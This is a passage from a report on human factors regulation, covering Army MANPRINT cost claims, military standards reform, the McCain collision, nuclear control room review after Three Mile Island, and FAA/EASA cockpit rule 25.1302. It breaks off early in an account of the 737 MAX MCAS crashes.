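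The analysts compared the Comanche with the two older helicopters it would replace, assuming that all three flew equally often. They took maintenance hours for the older helicopters from an Army regulation and those for the Comanche from its requirements, so they assumed that the new helicopter would be as easy to maintain as the Army had asked. They also could not always separate the effect of MANPRINT from that of the reliability and logistics programs. The return on investment depends heavily on which costs are included. Booher first gave a ratio of 122 to 1, using only planned spending over the next ten years, but his summary table gives about 44 to 1.

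In February 2004 the Army canceled the Comanche program. About $8 billion had gone into it and production had not started, according to Government Executive's *Army cancels Comanche helicopter program* (2004). The $3.29 billion in avoided costs and the 91 lives saved were forecasts for a fleet the Army never had. The cancellation does not show that the human factors work was poor, since it came amid a White House budget review and with tens of billions of dollars in costs still ahead. But it does mean that nobody can check the forecasts, and people should stop citing the $3.29 billion as a saving.

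The manufacturer of the Apache Longbow, an upgraded attack helicopter, corrected 80 MANPRINT problems, and Booher estimated that this avoided $268.8 million in costs. The manufacturer had analyzed only five of the fixes and estimated that they avoided $16.8 million. Booher multiplied this by 16, assuming that the five were typical. But one of his own charts labels them "high payoff", in which case his total is probably much too high.

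One of the five is still good evidence for human factors work. The Apache's seats collapse in a crash to absorb some of the impact, and new brackets in the cockpit would have stopped them from collapsing. Correcting the problem cost less than $10,000, and the Army could see that it was worth doing without a 20-year forecast.

The best evidence in Booher's report concerns the Fox, a vehicle that detects nuclear, biological and chemical contamination. An upgrade cut its crew from four to three and gave the remaining three more to do. The Army's operational evaluators judged the result "unsuitable and ineffective". Their judgment held up the vehicle until the Army had better evidence that three people could do the job, and the program came close to cancellation. Researchers from the Army Research Laboratory then combined two workstations into one, and their model predicted that a mission would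 take 22 minutes less. Their work cost about $60,000 and, by Booher's estimate, saved between $2 million and $4 million in testing and delay.

### The procurement reform of the 1990s

In June 1994, Defense Secretary William Perry told the services to stop citing military specifications and standards by default. Instead, they had to describe the performance they wanted, use commercial standards where they could, and get a waiver to use a military specification. Critics had long complained that detailed military rules raised prices and kept commercial companies away.

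The reform kept MIL-STD-1472 as a standard, and the department issued a new edition in 1999. The document on the contractor's work, by then called MIL-STD-46855, became a handbook on 31 January 1996. A military handbook offers guidance, and a contract cannot make it a requirement. The Department of Defense's *MIL-HDBK-46855A* (1999) nevertheless ran to 275 pages and absorbed an older handbook on the same subject.

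The change lasted 15 years. The Defense Standardization Council approved making the document a standard again on 6 May 2011, according to a list from the Defense Standardization Program (2011), and the Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-46855A* (2011) followed on 24 May.

This looks like a natural experiment, because the obligation to do human factors work disappeared and later returned while the knowledge and the design criteria stayed in place. If English's argument about competitive bidding is right, companies would have offered less of this work in the interim, because rivals who left it out could bid lower.

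The dates alone cannot confirm that prediction. Testing it would require counts of human factors staff, or of design faults found in service, from before 1996, between 1996 and 2011, and after 2011. Other changes would make even those counts hard to interpret. Defense budgets fell after the Cold War, so companies would probably have cut specialists under any rules. Contractors could also follow the handbook voluntarily, and the Army could still write MANPRINT into a competition or fail a vehicle in operational testing, as it had with the Fox.

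The human factors document's return in 2011 is slightly better evidence, because officials do not usually restore a requirement they think made no difference. However, the program's list gives no reason for the decision, and shows that the council had already restored a standard on electronic parts for space and launch vehicles in 2008. The human factors document may have come back as part of a wider retreat from the reform, rather than because anyone had measured the harm done by its absence.

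### The touch screens on the USS John S. McCain

On 21 August 2017 the destroyer USS John S. McCain turned into the path of a tanker, the Alnic MC, near Singapore. The ships collided and ten sailors died. The destroyer's crew controlled its steering and engines through touch screens. The captain had ordered a second sailor to take over the throttles while the helmsman kept steering, but the crew accidentally transferred the steering to the second station as well. The helmsman thought the steering had failed. The throttles for the two propeller shafts were not linked on the screen, so when the crew tried to slow the ship, only one shaft slowed at first, which made the turn worse.

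The National Transportation Safety Board, an independent federal agency that investigates accidents, published its findings in 2019. It concluded that the probable cause was the Navy's lack of effective oversight, which led to insufficient training and inadequate procedures on the bridge. It also found that the design of the touch-screen controls made the crew's errors more likely. That August the Navy announced it would put physical throttles back on its destroyers.

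The helmsman had to read a display to learn what an older control would have shown by its position, as did drivers with Fiat Chrysler's spring-back gear lever. By 2017 the Navy had had written criteria for controls and displays for almost half a century, but it still accepted these screens and used them at sea.

This could have happened because the purchase left out the human factors standards, or because it cited them and nobody enforced them. The screens may also have been able to pass a checklist item by item. The crew was confused about how two stations shared control of one ship, and a checklist that examines each display separately could easily miss that. The collision doesn't show which explanation is right, but under any of them, having a standard did not protect the crew.

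### The rules in 2026

The current version of MIL-STD-1472 is revision H, from September 2020. MIL-STD-46855A also remains current, and a catalog entry for the Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-46855* (2011) shows that officials revalidated it in 2016 and again in December 2020. The military's broader term for this work is human systems integration, which extends the idea behind MANPRINT to all the services. The department's April 2022 policy instruction, DoDI 5000.95, makes program managers responsible for considering human factors together with manpower, personnel, training, safety and related subjects.

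The instruction governs officials, while contractors are bound by their contracts. A buyer applies the Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-46855A* by citing all or part of it in a statement of work, and the department expects each program to adapt the requirements to its needs. This flexibility is sensible, since a radio does not need the same analysis as a helicopter, but it leaves the decision to a program office that has a budget and a deadline. If that office leaves the standard out, the contractor does not have to follow it.

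## Nuclear control rooms before and after Three Mile Island

MIL-STD-1472 applied only to companies that sold to the military. Electric utilities bought their control rooms from reactor vendors and engineering firms, and no federal rule required anyone to check the designs against human factors principles. In the mid-1970s the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which the utilities fund, hired a human factors team from Lockheed's missile and space company to review its members' control rooms.

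### The 1976 study of five control rooms

A team at Lockheed Missiles and Space Co. spent eighteen months studying five operating control rooms and their training simulators. According to the abstract of its 1976 report, *Human factors review of nuclear power plant control room design*, the team interviewed operators and trainers, watched operators work, analyzed their tasks and procedures, and reviewed past errors. It also used a checklist, which the 1977 journal version, *Human factors in the nuclear control room*, describes as based on military standards, the rules covered in the last section.

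Seminara, Eckert and colleagues (1979) summarized what they had seen in a later report, *Human Factors Methods for Nuclear Control Room Design*. In four of the five rooms, some displays were too far away to read properly and some controls were out of acceptable reach. On some boards, a control was so far from its display that using the two together took two people. Important equipment sat on racks behind the main boards, so operators had to leave their posts to see it. Where one control room served more than one reactor, designers sometimes made one reactor's boards the mirror image of another's, which is awkward for anyone who works on both.

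Operators knew about many of these problems. *Human Factors Engineering Enhancement of Nuclear Power-Plant Control Rooms* (1980), by Seminara, Pack and colleagues, describes long rows of identical controls that had led people to operate the wrong one. Some operators had painted the troublesome handles or fitted differently shaped knobs themselves, usually after a mishap. Chapanis had made similar changes for bomber crews during the war.

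The study showed that the control rooms made errors more likely, but not by how much, or whether any of those errors would ever wreck a reactor. A skeptical utility could point to plants that ran well, such as Unit 1 at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Between 1974 and 1979, it produced 76.7% of the electricity it could have produced at constant full power, against a national average of 63.8%. *A Review of the TMI Unit 1 Control Room from a Human Factors Viewpoint* concedes that few of the unit's operating problems could be traced clearly to the controls and displays. But output mostly reflects routine operation, and the Lockheed team was most worried about stressful situations.

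### Three years of further research

The 1976 report called for detailed human factors standards. EPRI responded by funding another study, in which the Lockheed team redesigned the panels for three plant systems and interviewed 20 control board designers. The reactor vendors cooperated, and Westinghouse gave the team a week with its engineers. The designers mostly liked the new panels. One noted, with some envy, that the researchers had no client demanding changes and no colleagues adding things after the layout was supposed to be final.

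The second report came out in June 1979, three months after the accident, and still described an urgent need for a design guide and for a standard that utilities could cite when buying a control room. The industry had paid to extend the 1976 findings rather than suppressing them, but nobody had turned them into a requirement.

The federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), was also studying the subject. An internal NRC memo from before the accident mentions a contract, worth about $100,000 a year, for the Aerospace Corporation to examine displays and operator performance at about five plants. The staff member in charge wanted to know how to reduce operator errors, particularly after an accident had begun, but the contract did not require any utility to do anything.

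### What the operators could see

At about four in the morning on 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators of Three Mile Island's Unit 2 stopped. The reactor shut itself down. Pressure in the cooling system rose and a relief valve opened, as it should have. The valve then stuck open, and the reactor began to lose its cooling water.

A light on the panel showed only whether the control system was sending the valve a signal to open, and nothing on the panel showed the valve's position. When the signal stopped, the light went out, and the operators took this to mean that the valve had closed. The plant's owners had added the light after a 1978 incident in which the operators had no indication at all.

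Other instruments gave clues. The pipe beyond the valve was hot, but the valve had been leaking before the accident, so high readings there were not new. The gauges for the tank that collected the escaping water were behind the main panel, the kind of arrangement the Lockheed team had criticized.

More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, and the operators had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. A shift supervisor later testified that at least 52 alarms were always lit, so alarms had already lost some of their meaning. Two valves left closed before the accident also blocked the backup water supply to the steam generators, and the operators took eight minutes to notice. A maintenance tag covered one of the indicator lights. In their 1980 article, Seminara and colleagues printed a photograph of a panel from their own work and asked in the caption what its caution tags were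 hiding.

No gauge showed the water level in the reactor. The operators relied on the level in the pressurizer, a connected tank that controls the system's pressure. That level was rising, so they concluded that the system had too much water and cut back the emergency cooling. But the water in the reactor was boiling, and steam was pushing water up into the pressurizer. More than two hours passed before anyone closed a second valve to stop the leak. By then the core was badly damaged. About half of it eventually melted, although little radioactive material escaped.

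A similar incident had already happened in September 1977, when a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio and the operators cut back the emergency cooling. They found the leak after about 20 minutes, with the reactor at low power, and no serious damage followed. By 1979 the industry had both this near miss and an expert study to learn from, but it had not acted decisively on either.

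### Essex, Rogovin and the Kemeny Commission

The NRC hired a Washington law firm to run an independent inquiry under Mitchell Rogovin, and the Essex Corporation, a human factors consultancy, evaluated the control room for it. *The Human Factor in Nuclear Power Plant Safety* (Hanauer, 1982) reproduces much of the Essex analysis and lists eight groups of human errors, three of which occurred before the accident began. Thomas Malone and colleagues at Essex argued that the phrase "human error" covers many causes, not all of which reflect badly on the operator. They sorted the causes into the operator's own condition, working conditions, equipment design, procedures and training.

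Drawing on this work, Rogovin's group attributed the operators' mistakes to factors outside their control, including misleading instruments, poor control room design, bad procedures and inadequate training. *Human Factors Considerations in the TMI-2 Accident* (1979), an early draft of the group's human factors section, was more careful to separate direct causes from factors that may only have contributed to the general confusion. The distinction matters because the valve light plainly misled people, but nobody can say what the operators would have done with fewer alarms.

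Rogovin's group also judged that the NRC had "virtually ignored" human factors engineering, operator training and the quality of utility management. This criticism is more credible because the NRC had commissioned the inquiry and lent most of the technical staff who worked on it. Hanauer, an NRC employee, agreed, and said that interested public groups had also thought about hardware and neglected people.

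President Carter appointed a separate commission under John Kemeny, a mathematician and the president of Dartmouth College. It reported in October 1979. Its recommendations on people covered management, the selection and training of operators, procedures and the control room. It wanted control rooms to clearly display and continuously record the information needed in an accident. Hanauer thought the detailed proposals of the commission's staff amounted to a revolution, because they would give concern for people the same weight as concern for hardware. Both inquiries found problems beyond the control panel, and Rogovin's group concluded that the main deficiencies in reactor safety were those of management.

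### What a plant had to submit

The NRC moved quickly by the standards of this history. It set up a task force in May 1979, which issued its first recommendations in July, according to the *TMI-2 Lessons Learned Task Force Final Report*. By June 1980 Essex had written a manual for the agency's new Division of Human Factors Safety. The manual, *Human Engineering Guide to Control Room Evaluation* (Mallory, Fleger and colleagues, 1980), set out each plant's duty to review its control room against the NRC's human factors guidelines, correct significant deficiencies, and report its methods and results. Essex based its draft guidelines on evaluations of nine control rooms, according to an NRC introduction to them. The agency published the guidelines as NUREG-0700 in September 1981.

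In December 1982 the NRC set out the procedure for reviewing control rooms at plants that were running or nearly finished. The utility first submitted a plan. A team that included human factors specialists then worked out what operators would need to see and do in an emergency, and compared this with the displays and controls on the boards. It also checked the room against human factors principles. Each mismatch was called a "human engineering discrepancy", and the team had to judge how serious an error it could cause. The utility's final report listed the corrections it would make, with a schedule, and justified any significant discrepancy it did not plan to correct. NRC staff evaluated the reports, with help from contractors, and visited some of the plants.

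A separate regulation of January 1982 required applicants to show the NRC a control room design that reflected "state-of-the-art human factor principles" before committing to build the panels. At first it applied only to a few pending applications, but the NRC later extended it to new reactor designs.

| | Operating and nearly finished plants | New designs |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the duty | NRC orders and license commitments after the accident | Federal regulation |
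| What the company submits | A plan, then a report on discrepancies and corrections | Evidence from the whole design process, including tests with operators |
| Main review text | NUREG-0700 | NUREG-0711, with NUREG-0700 for details |
| If the evidence is poor | The NRC can demand more changes, usually while the plant runs | The NRC can withhold approval |

NUREG-0711, from 1994, describes how NRC reviewers should judge a company's human factors program, from planning to monitoring after the plant opens. The NRC's *Human-System Interface Design Review Guidelines*, the current edition of NUREG-0700, provides the criteria for the displays and controls themselves. Both documents are guidance, and the legally binding requirements are in the regulations and licenses.

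Human factors passes all four tests of a formal place in the design of new reactors. In existing plants it passed the first three, but the release gate was weak because most of those plants already had permission to operate. For decades there were also few new designs to apply the stronger requirements to, because American utilities almost stopped ordering reactors. The first units to start up under the later licensing system, at Vogtle in Georgia, began commercial operation in 2023 and 2024.

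### The NRC's human factors staff

The Division of Human Factors Safety gave human factors a higher rank at the NRC than it had before the accident. It is unclear how many specialists the agency employed before and after, so the division is better evidence that the subject gained status than that its staff grew. According to an NRC contractor report, the division also paid the Pacific Northwest Laboratory to look for human factors problems at control stations outside the main control room and to assess whether NUREG-0700 was adequate for reviewing them.

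The commitment seems to have weakened later in the 1980s. The NRC appears to have ended its human factors research program around the middle of the decade and revived it a few years later, although it continued to review control rooms. EPRI also had to tell utility managers that human factors was a continuing effort, not a short-term fix. The NRC has kept at least part of its capacity, and *Translating Human Factors Research to Regulatory Guidance in the Nuclear Industry* (2025) describes a human factors staff that still reviews new control rooms and changes to old ones.

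### Paint, labels and guard rails

About 70 nuclear plants were operating in the United States in 1980, and the control boards for an even larger number of future plants were already designed or being assembled. Utilities expected a plant to last 40 years, so most of the work had to be retrofitting.

Seminara and colleagues divided the possible changes into those a plant could make while generating power and those that required a long shutdown. The first kind was cheap. A utility could mark off groups of related controls, put one large label over a group instead of repeating the same words on every meter, color the normal and dangerous ranges on the dials, and fit guard rails where people kept bumping into switches. Some chart recorders took up to four minutes to cycle through their readings, long enough for equipment to be irreversibly damaged. A fast-cycle control would let the operator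 jump to the reading they needed.

Seminara and colleagues expected substantial improvements but said that neither kind of change would fully correct a badly designed board. Moving or rewiring the instruments was mostly out of the question. They had shown the new panel designs to designers and trainers and walked through scenarios on mockups, but dynamic simulation was outside the project's scope, so they had no error rates to compare.

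Plants rewrote their emergency procedures, expanded simulator training and added new safety displays in the same years as they relabeled their panels. Operators plausibly made fewer serious errors afterward, but even with hindsight it is hard to tell how much the labels contributed. The main argument for the retrofits is that many of them were cheap and fixed faults that had already caused mistakes.

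### What the accident added to the evidence

Most of what the NRC required after 1979 was available in 1976. The checklist came from military standards, the methods were decades old, and the Lockheed team had already asked for both a standard and a design guide. The accident proved that confusion in a control room could destroy a reactor, and it made inaction damaging for the NRC as well as the utilities. *Organizational Context of Human Factors* (Perrow, 1982) lists highly publicized failures among the reasons for growing interest in human factors generally.

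But the accident did teach the specialists that a relief valve light can be bright, well labeled and easy to see, and still mislead operators if it shows the command sent to the valve rather than the valve's actual position. A survey of reach, labels and layout could miss this problem. EPRI's project manager acknowledged a related gap in the second Lockheed study, which had based its designs on starting up, changing power and shutting down, and had covered only a few emergencies, in less detail. After 1982, the reviews had to start with emergencies and identify what operators would need to know.

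## How airliner cockpit design came under a rule on human error

Airlines cannot put a new type of airliner into service until a government authority has certified its design. This requirement existed long before there was a general rule on pilots' mistakes. In the United States the authority is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and its design requirements for large airliners are in Part 25 of the aviation regulations. Several of them concerned the crew, but until 2013 none made a manufacturer design the cockpit as a whole to account for the errors that trained pilots make.

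### Scattered rules on controls, fatigue and crew size

In the 1990s, rules in Part 25 covered where controls sat and which way they moved, as well as the view from the windows and the visibility of instruments. Pilots had to be able to work without "unreasonable concentration or fatigue". Another rule set the minimum crew, based mainly on workload. One rule required designers to minimize crew errors, but only those made after something had failed.

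The FAA's *Installed Systems and Equipment for Use by the Flightcrew* (2013), an advisory circular for manufacturers, lists the gaps in the earlier rules. The rule on fatigue covered controls but had no criteria for displays. The rules on how controls move did not cover cursors or on-screen menus. Workload was a factor in deciding how many pilots an aircraft needed, but not in deciding whether its displays might mislead them.

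Europe's rules had the same weaknesses, and the European Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) thought they would be hard to enforce. According to its *Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) No 15/2004* (2004), a manufacturer determined to defend a poor design could easily contest the broadest rules, because phrases like "unreasonable concentration" had no agreed meaning.

Regulators had also sometimes accepted design features known to contribute to error because they expected training or procedures to reduce the risk. The FAA acknowledged this when it proposed the new rule in the Federal Register's *Installed Systems and Equipment for Use by the Flightcrew* (2011).

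### Nagoya, Cali and the 1996 report

On 26 April 1994, a China Airlines Airbus A300-600 was approaching Nagoya in Japan when the copilot accidentally triggered the mode for abandoning a landing. The crew pushed the nose down to continue the approach while the autopilot trimmed it up. The aircraft climbed steeply, stalled and crashed, killing 264 people.

On 20 December 1995 an American Airlines Boeing 757 hit a mountain near Cali, Colombia, and 159 people died. The crew had entered the letter R in the flight computer, expecting to get Rozo, a radio beacon near the airport. They got Romeo, a beacon near Bogotá, and the autopilot turned the aircraft toward it.

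After the Nagoya crash, the FAA set up a team from its own staff, NASA and the Joint Aviation Authorities (JAA), the body through which Europe's national regulators worked together before EASA existed. The team's report, *The Interfaces Between Flightcrews and Modern Flight Deck Systems* (1996), gives Nagoya as the main reason for the study and cites Cali as evidence that the problem went beyond one manufacturer.

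The team read accident, incident and research reports, and met manufacturers, airlines and pilots' associations. The study covered Boeing, Airbus, McDonnell Douglas and Fokker models, and the team heard concerns about pilots losing track of the automation's mode on all of them. Pilots described asking "What is it doing now?" and "Why did it do that?"

Like the stories that Fitts and Jones collected in the 1940s, this evidence could show what went wrong but not how often. The report makes a good case that automation had brought its own kinds of mistakes and that certification involved little checking for them. It does not show that automation had made flying more dangerous overall, and the team acknowledged that highly automated airliners generally had a better safety record than the generation before them.

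The team recommended that regulators evaluate whether a design might lead pilots to make errors or leave them unaware of what the aircraft was doing. It also wanted changes in training, operations and accident investigation, and warned that fixing one problem in isolation might make flying less safe.

### Why the rule took until 2013

The FAA took three years to turn the recommendation on certification into a formal task, which the FAA's *Flight Crew Error* (1999) dates to 22 July 1999. A joint US-European group, the Human Factors Harmonization Working Group, started that fall. The 1996 report had given the FAA many other things to do, which may explain part of the wait.

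The group needed almost five more years. Its members, who came from regulators, manufacturers and pilots' unions on both sides of the Atlantic, had to agree. They compared the existing rules with what was known about crew error and found 33 deficiencies serious enough to act on. Then, according to EASA, they spent over a year drafting a rule focused on crew error.

That draft matched the accident studies well, but the group could not make it workable. Part of it would have required manufacturers to prove that errors could not occur, which no test can establish. It also seemed to encourage companies to calculate the probability of an error, and the group agreed that there was no sound method for this. The group instead wrote a rule about design features known to affect error, such as unclear displays and unpredictable automation. It accepted the risk that a list of features could miss something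 that a general ban on error-prone design would catch. The group delivered its report on 15 June 2004.

EASA opened its own rulemaking task three weeks later and published a proposal in November, but it did not adopt the rule until September 2007. EASA's *Comment Response Document (CRD) to Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 15-2004* suggests that comments from the FAA and Airbus contributed to the delay. The FAA asked for changes to nearly every section of the guidance and had not yet written some of the replacement text. Airbus worried that Europe would move first and end up with a different rule from the American one. EASA reworked the guidance with these concerns in mind. FAA documents date Europe's adoption to 2006, but EASA's *ED Decision 2007/010/R* is dated 12 September 2007.

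The FAA had said it would follow EASA's lead, and EASA expected it to start immediately. But the FAA did not publish its proposal until February 2011 or the final rule until May 2013, although none of the companies and groups that commented had opposed it. The FAA had to complete a legal review, an economic analysis and a plain-language rewrite, but these hardly explain almost six years. A more likely reason is that the rule was no longer urgent, since any manufacturer that wanted to sell a new airliner in Europe already had to meet EASA's version.

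By comparison, the NRC published its control room guidelines two and a half years after Three Mile Island. It could act without waiting for other countries to agree.

In the meantime, the JAA issued an interim policy in March 2001 on how national authorities should add a special condition on human factors to a novel design. A special condition is an extra requirement for one aircraft design, and it becomes part of the certification basis, the set of rules the design must meet. By late 2004, EASA reported, the condition applied to the Airbus A380, the Boeing 7E7 (later the 787), the Embraer 170 and 190, and several business jets, including one from Cessna.

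### What section 25.1302 requires

The rule itself is the FAA's *Installed Systems and Equipment for Use by the Flightcrew* (2013), which has the same title as the advisory circular. It added section 25.1302 to Part 25. The section covers equipment that pilots use from their seats to operate the aircraft. A manufacturer must show that trained pilots can safely perform every task the equipment is for, using it alongside everything else in the cockpit. The equipment also has to meet four requirements:

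- **(a) Controls and information.** Pilots have the controls and the information they need for their tasks.
- **(b) Clarity, access and feedback.** Controls and information are clear and suitably precise, and the ones pilots need urgently or often are easy to get at. If safety depends on it, pilots can tell what effect their actions have had.
- **(c) Behavior.** The equipment behaves predictably, and pilots can intervene when the task calls for it.
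- **(d) Errors.** As far as practicable, the equipment helps pilots manage the errors that they can reasonably be expected to make when using it.

A manufacturer can meet the last requirement in several ways. The design can help pilots notice and undo a mistake, or make its effects obvious while the aircraft can still fly and land safely. It can discourage the mistake with a guard over a switch or a request for confirmation. Or the system can block the harmful effect automatically. The requirement applies only "as far as practicable" because protection can be excessive. For example, the FAA does not want so many guards on the engine shutdown control that pilots cannot shut down an engine quickly in an emergency.

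Paragraph (d) excludes poor manual flying, malice, recklessness and actions under threat. The European version is shorter and assumes that the crew is "acting in good faith". Both versions still cover deliberate choices that turn out to be wrong. The FAA gives the example of a crew that ignores a real alert because they think it is false. Mitsubishi asked the FAA to delete this example, but the FAA kept it because pilots learn to ignore real alerts when a system often gives false ones.

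### Getting a new autopilot mode approved

A crash near Strasbourg, France, illustrates the sort of design problem that section 25.1302 covers. Victor Riley, a human factors specialist, writes in Aviation Today that the crew of an Airbus A320 wanted to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees. The autopilot was in a different mode, so they instead commanded a descent of 3,300 feet per minute, which was much too steep, and the aircraft hit a mountain. One knob set both the angle and the rate of descent, and a button switched between the two modes, which looked only slightly different on the display.

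Suppose a manufacturer wants its new airliner to have a descent-angle mode that shares a knob with the vertical-speed mode. Under the FAA's circular, the manufacturer would first write down the mode's intended function and what the pilots have to do. A claim that the mode "enhances situation awareness" would be too vague. The manufacturer would have to explain that the pilot selects the mode, sets an angle, checks that the autopilot has accepted it, watches the descent, and leaves the mode if air traffic control assigns a different altitude.

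Next, the manufacturer would assess how novel and complex the mode is, and how closely it depends on other systems. A mode that gives an old knob a second meaning and also affects the engines and displays would need closer examination than a new reading light. The manufacturer and the FAA would then agree on a plan, ideally early enough that changing the design is still cheap. The plan would include a table matching each requirement to the evidence for it. For this mode, part of the table might look like this:

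| Requirement | What the manufacturer has to show | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Controls and information | Pilots can select the mode, set the angle, see the setting and cancel it | Drawings and a description of the design |
| (b) Clarity, access and feedback | Pilots can tell whether they are setting an angle or a speed, even in bright sunlight or turbulence | Laboratory test of the display; simulator sessions |
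| (c) Behavior | The display always shows the active mode and makes any automatic change of mode obvious | Analysis of the mode changes; simulator sessions |
| (d) Errors | A pilot who picks the wrong mode notices in time and can recover | Simulator sessions with a late change of approach; flight test |

Some of this evidence may come from older aircraft. If the manufacturer has already certified an identical knob, it can submit a "statement of similarity" for the parts that have not changed. But the FAA advises caution, because two features that worked well in separate cockpits may conflict when combined.

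The circular also addresses the problem operators had with the relief valve light at Three Mile Island. The position of a switch is not enough feedback if the crew needs to know what the system actually did. For the descent-angle mode, the display would have to show that the autopilot is now flying an angle. Lighting up the button the pilot pressed would not be enough.

The manufacturer would then run evaluations, usually without an FAA official present and often on a mockup or simulator that does not yet match the final design. Line pilots might fly an approach and receive a last-minute change, as the Strasbourg crew did. If they make no errors, the scenario may have been too easy. Several errors may be the result of a flawed design, but also of too little training or an unrealistically hard scenario.

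The formal tests come later, with an FAA official present and equipment that matches the design awaiting approval. Flight tests usually come last because they are the most realistic, although crews can try only what is safe. The FAA then finds that the mode complies, or asks for more evidence or a design change. It will not certify the aircraft until every requirement is met.

The FAA sets no limit on the number of errors because it considers doing so unfeasible, and it knows of no validated method for predicting how likely a given error is. This is reasonable, since a handful of pilots in a simulator can't reveal a mistake that happens once in a million flights. But without a limit, the finding depends heavily on the judgment of the people who choose the scenarios and interpret the results.

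### Complaints about cost, subjectivity and staff

Six organizations commented on the US proposal. Boeing welcomed it and had no specific comments on the rule, Airbus commented only on the circular, and the Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), the pilots' union, supported both the rule and the circular. ALPA also wanted the FAA to favor designs that keep pilots involved instead of leaving them to monitor. The FAA declined to require this for all equipment because it could add a lot of work.

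Cessna, which makes business jets, called the rule's content "good and valuable" but expected documenting compliance to be a large burden, because it would have to hire human factors specialists and follow a more methodical process. Garmin, which makes cockpit electronics, also thought the FAA had underestimated the cost. The FAA replied that new aircraft would have to meet the European rule anyway, so the American one would add no cost. Later in the same document, the FAA wrote that it had received no comments on a similar finding in its proposal, which is hard to reconcile with its own account of Cessna's and Garmin's comments.

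Cessna's second objection was that the criteria were "highly subjective", and that regulators with little experience of them would disagree with one another. The FAA answered that disagreement came from having no criteria at all, and that practice would refine the methods. Both arguments had some merit. In 2018 CATA, an international group of certification authorities, put the rule on its worklist. According to its *Installed systems and equipment for use by the flight crew (25.1302)* (2018), interpretations had diverged even though the rule and guidance were harmonized. The group has since closed the item.

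The complaint about staff was harder to answer. The FAA lets approved engineers, many of whom work for manufacturers, make some findings of compliance on its behalf. Cessna pointed out that the FAA had no such arrangement for human factors, so a company might have to wait for one of the agency's few specialists. The FAA conceded that it was still defining the role of its own human factors specialists, and it planned to limit outside engineers' authority until they had gained experience.

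For new designs, then, human factors clearly met every test for having a formal place except the one on named staff. The FAA had human factors specialists, but possibly too few.

### Whether the rule changed practice

The FAA said its 2013 rule would bring US and European requirements into line "without affecting current industry design practices". It claimed no additional safety benefit because it found that manufacturers already met the European standard or intended to. This assessment was probably accurate for large manufacturers, and the rule's main effect was to write into American law what they already had to do for Europe.

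But regulators may have prompted the companies to adopt these practices. In its comments to EASA, Airbus complained that the 2001 interim policy had already required "heavy additional demonstrations". Airbus had an interest in overstating the burden, but the complaint would be odd if the company had been doing all the same work anyway. In 2004, Riley also described companies working with regulators on "human factors certification plans", because officials had begun asking for them before there was a rule.

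Some of that extra work was paperwork. EASA expected documents to take considerably more effort when they had to satisfy a regulator than when they were only for a manufacturer's internal use. Riley also reported that some manufacturers already considered human factors from the start of development. So the regulators changed what companies had to demonstrate, but it is less clear how much they changed the cockpits.

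Garmin's comments cast some doubt on the FAA's view that the industry already complied. Garmin wrote that "very few applicants have truly complied" with the European rule, partly because most projects modify existing aircraft and often do not have to meet the latest requirements. A separate rule on changed designs determines when those projects must meet them, and it later mattered for the Boeing 737 MAX. Bombardier had warned EASA that the new process could reward manufacturers for keeping old systems with poor human factors, since improved systems would be examined more closely. Honeywell made a similar point about companies that develop new technology.

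The evidence suggests that European regulators changed what large manufacturers had to prove from about 2001, and that the FAA largely formalized that change twelve years later. The accidents and the 1996 report still matter. Harris, in *Human factors for flight deck certification*, calls that report the stimulus for the European rule. It is much harder to say whether the rule has prevented accidents, because few completely new airliners have appeared since 2007, and training, warning systems and air traffic control have also changed.

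### The rule since 2013

As of 6 August 2026, the US text had not changed since the FAA adopted it, according to the government's online edition (eCFR, *§ 25.1302 Installed systems and equipment for use by the flightcrew*). EASA's published rules also keep the 2007 wording of the European requirement for large airplanes. AIN's *EASA Intros Human Factors to Rotorcraft Cockpit Design* (2021) reported that EASA extended human factors requirements that year to the cockpits of small and large helicopters.

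In September 2013, four months after the FAA published its rule, the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group (2013), a joint group of regulators and industry, sent the agency 18 recommendations on how crews use modern cockpit systems to manage an aircraft's path. Manufacturers and regulators are still discussing how to anticipate pilots' errors during design. In December 2024, the General Aviation Manufacturers Association submitted a report on this, GAMA's *Predictive Flightcrew Human Error Analysis* (2024), to the American, European, Canadian and Brazilian authorities.

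## The Boeing 737 MAX and the limits of a human factors rule

The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017, almost four years after it adopted section 25.1302, the rule on cockpit design and pilot error. By March 2019 two of the aircraft had crashed, killing 346 people. In both accidents a faulty sensor led an automatic system to push the nose down repeatedly, and the pilots did not respond as Boeing had assumed they would.

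### What MCAS did

The MAX had larger engines than the previous generation of 737s. The larger engines tended to push the nose up when the aircraft already had a high angle of attack, the angle at which the wings meet the oncoming air. If that angle gets too high, the wings stall. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which brought the nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail.

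In *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) described how MCAS worked. It operated only when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted. If the angle of attack reading was too high, MCAS trimmed the aircraft nose-down. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading was still too high five seconds later, MCAS trimmed nose-down again. The aircraft had two angle of attack sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

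On 29 October 2018, the left sensor on Lion Air flight 610 read about 20 degrees higher than the right. The captain's control column shook to warn of a stall, and the two pilots' speed and altitude displays disagreed. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS trimmed the nose down for ten seconds. The pilots trimmed it back up, and five seconds later MCAS trimmed it down again. They later countered more than 20 of these movements in six minutes, but the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

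The day before, a different crew had landed the same aircraft safely despite the same failure. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a third pilot riding in the cockpit worked out what was happening and told the crew to use two switches that cut electric power to the stabilizer. The captain reported the warnings afterward but did not mention the switches.

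On 7 November the FAA ordered airlines to add instructions for this failure to the flight manual, including the use of those switches. The crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 appear to have used them on 10 March 2019, but the stabilizer was still too far nose-down. With the electric power off, they could move it only by turning a wheel by hand, which gets harder as the aircraft goes faster. The flight data suggest they turned the power back on about half a minute before impact. MCAS moved the stabilizer nose-down again, and all 157 people on board died.

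### Four seconds to respond

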